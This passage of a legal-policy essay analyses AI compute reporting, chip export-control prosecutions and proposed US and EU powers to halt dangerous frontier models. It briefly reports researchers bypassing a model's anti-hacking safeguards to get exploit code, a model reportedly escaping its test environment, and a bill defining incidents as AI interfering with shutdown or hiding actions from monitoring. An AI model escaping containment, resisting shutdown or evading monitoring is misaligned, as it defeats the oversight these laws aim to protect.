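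The checks applied only to foreign customers. If Tarn is an American company, its cloud provider would have had no duty under these standards to identify it. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, partly under Executive Order 14110, had the same limit. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department hadn't completed the rule when Trump revoked the order. Both proposals were meant mainly to keep American computing power from foreign adversaries, and customer checks designed for that purpose do little to expose a domestic developer that lies about its compute.

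S. 5616 would have punished noncompliance with fines of up to $1 million a day. Only people who knowingly deployed a model that the office had prohibited would have faced prison, for up to ten years. The bill had no separate penalty for false reports, so government lawyers would have faced the same difficulty as with false incident reports under the FRONTIER Act.

The Center for AI Policy (2025), a research organisation in Washington, later published a model law, the Responsible AI Act, for legislators to borrow from. It proposed minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centres. The standards would apply to the data centre where the computing happens, so it might have to check domestic as well as foreign developers. The center's *Model Legislation* (2025) also lists hardware monitoring among its main policies. An earlier version, described in *Model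 Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combined hardware reporting with civil and criminal liability.

The 2025 model law would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. At $2 per chip-hour, Tarn's main run would have cost about $167 million, so Tarn would be exempt without lying. One advantage of a spending threshold over a compute threshold is that payments leave records with banks, suppliers and tax authorities. But a company can still manipulate the figure by shifting costs between projects or renting chips cheaply from a business partner.

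A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 calls for officials to write a plan with proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could eventually make some self-reporting unnecessary, but it would also give the government a detailed view of companies' private work. The bill leaves most of the difficult choices to the officials who write the plan.

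### The notice to the European Commission

The EU has the clearest such duty now in force. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose model reaches the threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission and include the information needed to show this. The two weeks allowed for notifying can start before the model reaches the threshold, once the developer learns that it will. At a steady pace, Tarn's main run would have passed 10^25 operations after about ten days. Tarn had planned the run long before, so its two weeks probably began before training did.

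A developer therefore has to estimate. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. That protects an honest company whose run turns out somewhat larger than planned, but not Tarn, whose true total under the EU's broader count, about 1.5 × 10^26, is nearly 19 times what it reported.

The Act also gives developers an honest way to avoid the duties. In its notice, a developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risks even though it meets the compute threshold. The Commission may reject the argument. The American laws and bills on frontier developers have no equivalent, so developers there have slightly more reason to understate their compute.

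A developer that stays silent may still be caught, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission publishes a list of designated models. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the list should include nearly every model sold in Europe that California regulates. A Californian official who saw Tarn's model on it would have a reason to ask questions. Likewise, a developer that lies in Europe has to keep lying in America. If the Commission discovered the lie, it could fine Tarn up to 3 percent of turnover, or about $30 million.

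### False statements in export control

Courts already convict people for deceiving the government about AI hardware, but only when the hardware crosses borders. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. Whether a sale is lawful depends on who will use the chips and where. Sellers mostly have to rely on buyers for this information, so buyers sign end-user statements declaring who will use the goods and for what.

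The main offence is in 50 U.S.C. 4819, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It forbids false or misleading statements, and the concealment of material facts, in connection with an export, an export-control document or an investigation. Because the statute covers misleading statements, the argument that succeeded for Patrick Thompson, the Chicago borrower, wouldn't work here. The ban also covers statements made to the government indirectly, so a buyer who lies to a chip seller, knowing that the seller will repeat the lie in an export filing, can break the law without speaking to an official.

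Under the department's regulations, these statements remain in effect. A buyer who truthfully says that servers will stay in Malaysia but later decides to move them must tell the department. The AI laws impose no equally strong duty on developers. California and New York only permit developers to correct their incident reports.

Wilful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also bar the offender from exporting and impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A false statement about $500 million of servers could therefore bring a civil penalty of $1 billion. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it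 to China, and would apply the same penalties, set out in section 4819, to violations of either ban.

These export laws don't cover Tarn's report on training compute, because Tarn didn't export anything. A developer that lies about what it trained on its chips domestically may have committed no crime unless a federal official asked, even though lying about the destination of the same chips can lead to 20 years in prison.

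### The servers sent through Southeast Asia

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from a US manufacturer widely believed to be California-based Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

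According to the indictment, as Fox News describes it, Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers purportedly for that company, which then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

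Prosecutors say the plan required lying to both the manufacturer and the government. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Deception, 'dummy servers' enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*, reports that the men allegedly deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff repeatedly. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers that didn't work, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the inspecting officer about servers that were already in China.

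Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. None is a separate charge of making false statements, although lies were central to the alleged scheme. Prosecutors often prefer to charge the larger plan, because a jury then hears the lies described as steps towards something easily seen as wrong. The export controls count alone carries up to 20 years in prison. A judge is due to sentence Sun in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

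His plea doesn't prove that the other two are guilty. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and Chang remains a fugitive. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro, which says that it is cooperating and that an independent review found its current senior managers didn't know of the alleged scheme. A company was convicted in an earlier set of cases, which prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper. Hao Global, based in Texas, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips with falsified paperwork.

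The Super Micro case is discouraging for anyone who wants suppliers to report on their customers. If the allegations are true, the servers reached China even though the manufacturer had compliance staff and the government carried out a physical inspection. A supplier can unknowingly send the government a false report because its customer lied. Here the customer allegedly also had help from inside the supplier, which is harder to guard against.

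Customer checks do sometimes work. Shortly after the first indictment, prosecutors charged three other men with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. These charges are also unproven. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the men failed its checks and received no chips from it. This is Nvidia's own account, and the company can't count smugglers it fails to detect.

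### Megaspeed and the bills that followed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a large customer of Nvidia, hasn't reached a court. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list the next month. The department didn't act publicly for another year and a half.

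On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It will normally refuse them a licence. In its rule, which Bot Mutiny quotes in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department gives a "significant risk" of diversion as the reason and doesn't say that any took place. The government can therefore cut off a suspected company's supplies without proving that the company lied. This may hurt a cloud company that depends on American chips more than a fine would. It is also a severe measure against a company that may be innocent.

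The delay drew complaints from both parties. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill to require a listing decision within 30 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, write that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

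On 16 November the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers use restricted chips by renting them in overseas data centres. Members of Congress went further and circulated language for the annual defence bill, including a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. A ban on remote access would give cloud providers a strong reason to find out who their customers are, and some customers a strong reason to lie about it.

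The lawmakers also drew on the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learn that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. If location checks become reliable, a warehouse full of dummy servers will be much less useful, but the checks still won't show what a developer trained on chips that are where it said they were.

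## Who may order a halt, and how the order can be contested

The US government has applied export controls to frontier models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two new models from the AI developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all users and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Congress has never passed a law on halting dangerous models, so the department relied on a law on exporting goods and technology.

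### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report, and it issued its order three days after the models' release.

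Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use the models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter didn't restrict Americans' access, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

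Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new frontier models. In its later tests, less capable models, including competitors', found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was testing its own product, but outsiders have little to compare the results with because the letter gave no technical reasons.

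On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless programming requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

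The legal basis for the order was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Lawfare says such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, a reach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

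It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer receives answers to questions, but never the model's weights. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, and a bill pending in Congress would extend the department's authority to remote access. The department's best argument is probably that someone can take some of a model's abilities abroad through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the department's rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program isn't an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

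Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for the suit. A developer in Anthropic's position would have had few grounds to sue, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies.

### The finding of imminent catastrophic risk

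Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could also limit the order to particular users or purposes, or let the model run only with specified safeguards.

The required finding is less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Read literally, this requires the risk to be near but not the disaster itself. The bill also sets no minimum probability. A court might still read "imminent" more strictly, since the word would otherwise add almost nothing to the definition.

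The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model launching a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or giving help with a weapon that "is not publicly available". In June, Anthropic could have relied on that last phrase, since other public models found the same vulnerabilities. The government might have answered that Amazon's technique was only the first bypass anyone had found.

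Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Halt orders would then be less frequent and more credible, because an official whose only strong power is for emergencies has a reason to call every serious problem an emergency.

The Secretary would have to put the facts and reasons behind the finding in writing and consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A technical assessment would have to accompany the finding only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, and it would have to use those methods. This gives officials a reason not to publish their methods, so Congress should make publication compulsory.

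### From a provisional order to a final one

Every halt under the bill would start with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger were too imminent, the Secretary could skip these steps but would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe the source of the risk, any known fix and the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic's letter in June gave no such details.

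Suppose the Secretary serves Tarn Labs with a provisional order on 1 March. If Tarn and the Secretary both use all the time allowed, the dates are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for Tarn to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 14 April | The Secretary issues a final order |
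| 15 April | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 13 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Tarn could speed this up by applying early. If it applied on 2 March, the Secretary would have to decide by 1 April, and the provisional order would lapse a week after the decision unless a final order replaced it. Once Tarn has applied, the Secretary can't issue a final order without first deciding the application, and so risks losing the order by missing the deadline. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

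At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show Tarn all the information behind the order. Intelligence agencies would probably resist this, because the bill makes no exception for classified material. The Secretary would also have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than a preponderance of the evidence. The Secretary, who ordered the model shut down, would also decide the outcome of the hearing.

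A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts. This is one of the bill's best features because the Secretary has to justify keeping a model off. Without an expiry date, an official could leave the model off simply because that is usually safer than letting a risky model return and taking the blame if something goes wrong.

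Tarn could also apply to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if Tarn meets the conditions stated in it, or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. After refusing once, the Secretary can summarily dismiss further applications that are based on nothing new.

### Review in one court

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review an order, and normally only once the order was final. The court would have to set a timetable within 10 days of the filing and move as fast as possible, though the bill sets no deadline for the court's judgment. The suit wouldn't automatically suspend the order, so Tarn would have to persuade the judge to suspend it. Either side could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

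The judge could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, judges ask whether the official considered the relevant facts and gave reasons that fit them, not whether they themselves would have made the same decision. They usually defer to agencies on scientific predictions. Tarn would therefore have a better chance if it showed that the Secretary had ignored its test results than if it argued that its model was safe.

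The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one exists. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court may ever consider whether the facts justified it. Tarn could lose six weeks of sales because of a mistaken order and be unable to challenge it in court.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after a "covered incident". An incident counts if unintended behaviour by an AI system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It can also count without any harm if the system interferes with a shutdown instruction, conceals a capability or action from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

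The wording on unintended goals is extremely broad and arguably covers a customer-service program that hands out refunds against its instructions. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The bill also lists milder measures that the Secretary must consider when writing rules on what developers should be able to do. They include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and returning users to an earlier version. Such measures would have suited the dispute over Fable 5, where the concern was one kind of request.

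A developer would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it eventually ends the order. The developer would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no procedure for lifting one when the danger has passed. Congress would do better to combine this bill's early access to a court with the FRONTIER Act's time limits.

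The bill excludes incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and during other structured testing. This is partly sensible, because developers would test less if every failure they provoked could lead to a shutdown. But the exclusion might also cover a real escape. OpenAI could have argued that the model that broke out of its test environment in July was still being tested. The government would have answered that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the model had left. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", though, so OpenAI might have won.

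The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties. If only a developer's own staff use a model, the Secretary probably couldn't shut it down, however dangerous it was. Read literally, the bill wouldn't cover even a new public model in its first year, because the $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. The Secretary could correct this by rule, since the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions. The FRONTIER Act's power over development and internal use is still the better design, because a model may be dangerous for months before anyone sells it.

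### Halt powers in Europe and in a model law

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It may also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request. Before the Commission acts, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

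A developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the matter is urgent. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. As under the FRONTIER Act, suing doesn't automatically suspend the decision, and a developer that misses the deadline generally can't dispute the decision's validity later. But under EU law, the developer can go to court from the first day. Article 93 mostly concerns models on the market, so it probably wouldn't cover the copy that Tarn left running for its engineers.

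The Center for AI Policy's model Responsible AI Act also includes emergency powers meant to let officials stop AI work that threatens a major disaster. Emergency powers over the whole field would be most useful against a danger that several developers share, such as a bypass that works on all their models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to serve an order on each developer separately.

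### The due-process argument

The most serious legal objection to the FRONTIER Act is that a developer might have to obey, or pay for disobeying, an order that no judge had examined. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and switching off a commercial model takes something valuable from Tarn.
2. Due process includes a fair opportunity to contest the decision, early enough to make a difference.
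3. While a provisional order is in force, courts can't review it, and the only hearing is before the official who issued it.
4. Tarn can't safely disobey the order to get a ruling, because the penalties grow every day and a wilful violation is a crime.
5. If the government sues to enforce a final order, the court can't reconsider whether the order was valid.

The bill would therefore allow the government to enforce some orders that the developer never had a fair chance to challenge.

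*Ex parte Young* (1908) is the best precedent for a developer contesting a halt order. Minnesota had cut railway fares and threatened railway employees who charged more with up to five years in prison. A railway company could test the law only if someone was willing to break it. The Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to deter a company from challenging a law in court are unconstitutional, whether or not the fares were fair.

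*Yakus v. United States* (1944) favours the government. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, was on trial for selling beef above the wartime price limit and wanted to argue that the limit was invalid. Congress had created a separate procedure for such challenges, with review in a special court, and Yakus hadn't used it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and the rule barring his argument from the criminal trial.

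*Yakus* applies well to the bill's final orders. Tarn could challenge one in Washington and ask the judge to suspend it, whereas the special court in *Yakus* had no power to suspend a price limit while it considered the case. If Tarn had that chance, it isn't unfair to stop it from raising the same challenge in a later penalty suit. This makes the second half of the fifth step much weaker than it looks.

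Provisional orders are harder to defend. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a Wyoming mine owner refused to post the names of two union representatives its miners had chosen, and sued before the regulator had penalised it. The Supreme Court told it to use the mining law's own procedure, under which no penalty would fall due until a commission and an appeals court had fully reviewed the dispute. The Court suggested that a company might have a better case if obeying was very costly and the penalties were severe enough to create a "constitutionally intolerable choice".

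Posting two names costs a mine almost nothing, but 45 days offline would cost Tarn about $123 million in sales if all of its billion dollars in yearly revenue came from the suspended model. If the Secretary never issued a final order, Tarn also couldn't get the later review that reassured the Court in *Thunder Basin*. Criminal charges would strengthen Tarn's argument, because the Court held in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) that the government can't use an administrative order to prove a crime if the defendant never had meaningful review of that order.

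The government replies that it sometimes can't wait for a hearing. If a model is about to disable a power grid, a hearing next week is too late, and the harm from wrongly letting the model keep running may be irreversible. The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines before any hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on whether a suspended bank officer could return to work.

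Both cases had protections that the bill lacks. The mining law gave an operator a decision on temporary relief within five days and access to a court after that. The bank officer was under indictment, so a grand jury had already found probable cause against him. Urgency justifies letting the Secretary stop a model before defending the order, but it doesn't justify making a judge wait six weeks to intervene when the judge can hold an emergency hearing within a day.

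A better answer to part of the objection is that the bill leaves courts open to claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. Tarn could therefore make the due-process argument immediately, although it couldn't argue that the Secretary had misread its test results. I suspect courts would uphold the power to suspend a model provisionally but refuse to punish a developer for breaching an order it never had a chance to challenge. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the district court review provisional orders within a few days, without automatically suspending them.

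### The right to a jury

A developer facing civil penalties may also have a right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before the agency's own judge. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury because the case closely resembled a traditional fraud lawsuit.

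The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this difficulty, because the Attorney General would have to sue for penalties in federal court. A jury could decide whether Tarn had left a copy running, but not whether the Secretary had been right to issue a final order.

Developers would certainly cite *Jarkesy* against the AI Kill Switch Act, which would allow penalties without a lawsuit. The government would rely on *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977), which let an agency penalise breaches of workplace-safety rules without a jury and which *Jarkesy* didn't overrule. Ignoring a shutdown order looks more like breaking a safety rule than like fraud, so the government would have a reasonable chance of defending penalties for it. Its case would be much weaker against a developer that falsely confirmed it had shut the model down, since lying to an official to avoid an order is very close to fraud.

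### Political misuse

The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce at will, and might want a developer halted to punish its politics or help its competitor. The June order raised that suspicion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reported speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The Amazon report offers an innocent explanation, but the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not rule out an improper motive.

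The FRONTIER Act would make such secrecy harder. The Secretary would have to send each order, with reasons, to four congressional committees within three days of issuing it. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders and explain any redactions. Section 8 would become the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such restriction would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

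This exclusivity rule would have helped Anthropic in June, but perhaps not enough. The Commerce letter relied on the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models, and the department could have argued that this was a separate ground to which the rule didn't apply. Officials who wanted to avoid the bill's procedure could use similar wording in future, unless Congress extends the rule to export-control orders that in practice shut a model down.

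The bill offers the least protection at the provisional stage. The Secretary needn't publish a provisional order, and the courts' power to hear constitutional claims may be too narrow to help a victim of retaliation. If the Secretary suspended Tarn's model because Tarn's chief executive had criticised the president, Tarn would be challenging the misuse of a valid law, not the law itself. Courts are reluctant to find that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so they might hear the case anyway. It would be safer for the bill to allow retaliation claims expressly.

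A government can also get what it wants by threatening an order without issuing one. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force, another developer limited a new launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government evaluators expanded early access to its models and set aside computing power for government research. It had worked with those evaluators for almost two years and may have made the same promises anyway. The bill's hearings and time limits protect a developer only after it receives an order.

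### Where the bills stand

The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, hoped for a hearing in November. Crowell & Moring reported that the bill had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November.

Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal act, and that the full text was still unavailable ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, also describe broader incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of these reported changes concerns the procedure for halt orders, and Obernolte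 hadn't agreed to them by 1 December.

Representative Ted Lieu sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, and plans to push for it in the new Congress. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic proposal that would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. That would halt work by statute, without requiring an official to make a finding about any particular model.

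Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump could veto a halt-order bill, and he would have a particular reason to veto the FRONTIER Act, which would restrict a power his administration has already used. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the bill's supporters would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

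## What counts as defying a halt order

A developer or supplier defies a halt order if the order is in force, they have notice of it, its command is clear, and they do something it forbids or fail to do something it requires. When Tarn Labs cut off its customers but left one copy of its model running for its engineers, the order was in force and Tarn had received it. Whether Tarn defied the order depends on exactly what it required Tarn to stop.

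Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, an order would take effect when the Secretary of Commerce serves it on the developer, but it would have to include a timeline for compliance. If the order allows Tarn six hours to comply, an answer its model gives a customer in the fifth hour is not evidence of defiance. An order stops binding the developer when it lapses. If Tarn's final order lapses on 13 July, Tarn can run the model on 14 July, though it would still owe penalties for running it in May.

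Service gives the developer notice. The order would also bind affiliates, successors, and anyone else who has actual notice of it and acts in concert with the developer to do what it forbids. A cloud company that has never heard of the order could keep renting servers to Tarn. The wording on who is bound closely follows Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers injunctions. The drafters evidently had injunctions in mind, so the best guide to how judges would read a halt order is the law of contempt, under which courts punish people who disobey injunctions.

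### Unclear orders

In *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, the Supreme Court held that a court may find a creditor in civil contempt of a bankruptcy discharge order only if there is no "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order allowed the creditor's conduct, according to Willamette Law Online's *Taggart v. Lorenzen, Executor of the Estate Of Brown* (2019). Bradley Taggart went bankrupt while his former business partners were suing him, and the discharge order freed him from his earlier debts. The partners then pursued him for legal fees incurred after the bankruptcy, believing that the order didn't cover those fees.

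The test is objective, so Tarn couldn't escape liability by showing that its lawyers sincerely believed the order allowed the engineers' copy, if no reasonable reader would have agreed. A later ruling, *Clearent LLC v. Nacion*, also applies *Taggart* this way and adds that the order must be definite and specific, because people are entitled to explicit notice of what it forbids.

*Taggart* concerns court orders, and Tarn would be in contempt only if it disobeyed an injunction. If it disobeyed the Secretary, it would owe the bill's own penalties. But the federal appeals court in Washington, which would hear appeals in these penalty suits, applies a similar rule to agencies. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), it accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of a rule on toxic chemicals but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the company couldn't have known of that reading in advance.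 A vague halt order would therefore be hard to enforce, whether through the bill's penalties or through contempt.

### What the developer has to stop

Engineers can stop a model in several ways. They can end a training run by halting the program, but training programs regularly save copies of the weights, so the run can restart from the last copy. They can stop inference, the running of a model to produce answers, by unloading the model from the servers. They can close the public service while staff and automated tools inside the company keep using the model. They can also secure the weights by deleting spare copies and limiting who can open the rest, so that a thief or a disobedient employee can't start the model again.

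The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If the Secretary suspended only deployment, Tarn's engineers could lawfully keep their copy. If the Secretary also suspended internal use, keeping it would clearly breach the order once the deadline for compliance had passed. An order to "take the model offline" would be a mistake, because Tarn could argue that a copy on a closed internal network is offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. Congress, lists both terminating user access and stopping inference among the actions that can be ordered. An order to stop inference would cover the engineers' copy, but an order to terminate user access might not.

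A total ban on internal use would stop Tarn from running the model, which it may need to do to find the fault and test a repair. Without a repair, it may never get the order lifted. The Secretary could allow use for specified purposes and should nearly always allow safety testing, within limits. Safety testing would include a few researchers probing the model on an isolated machine, but not 200 engineers using it to write product code.

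The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a halt order to preserve the weights and the telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary of Homeland Security that it has carried out the order. A company that switched the model off could therefore still breach the bill by failing to do any of these things. It also could not delete every copy of the model, though that would be the surest way to stop it. The duty to preserve is sensible, since investigators may need the model to learn what went wrong.

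The FRONTIER Act recognises that storing a model can create a catastrophic risk, but it would let the Secretary suspend only development, deployment and internal use. The Secretary could allow Tarn to use the model on condition that it secures the weights. It is less clear that the Secretary could forbid all use and also dictate how Tarn stores the weights. Tarn might therefore obey a halt order completely and still leave the weights on a badly protected server.

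### Models made from the halted model

Suppose Tarn shuts everything down and then trains a new model on the old one's earlier answers. The new model might inherit much of the hacking ability that alarmed the Secretary. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act covers any model that a developer makes by modifying the halted model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or storing the weights less precisely. It also covers models developed after service of the order and trained "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer).

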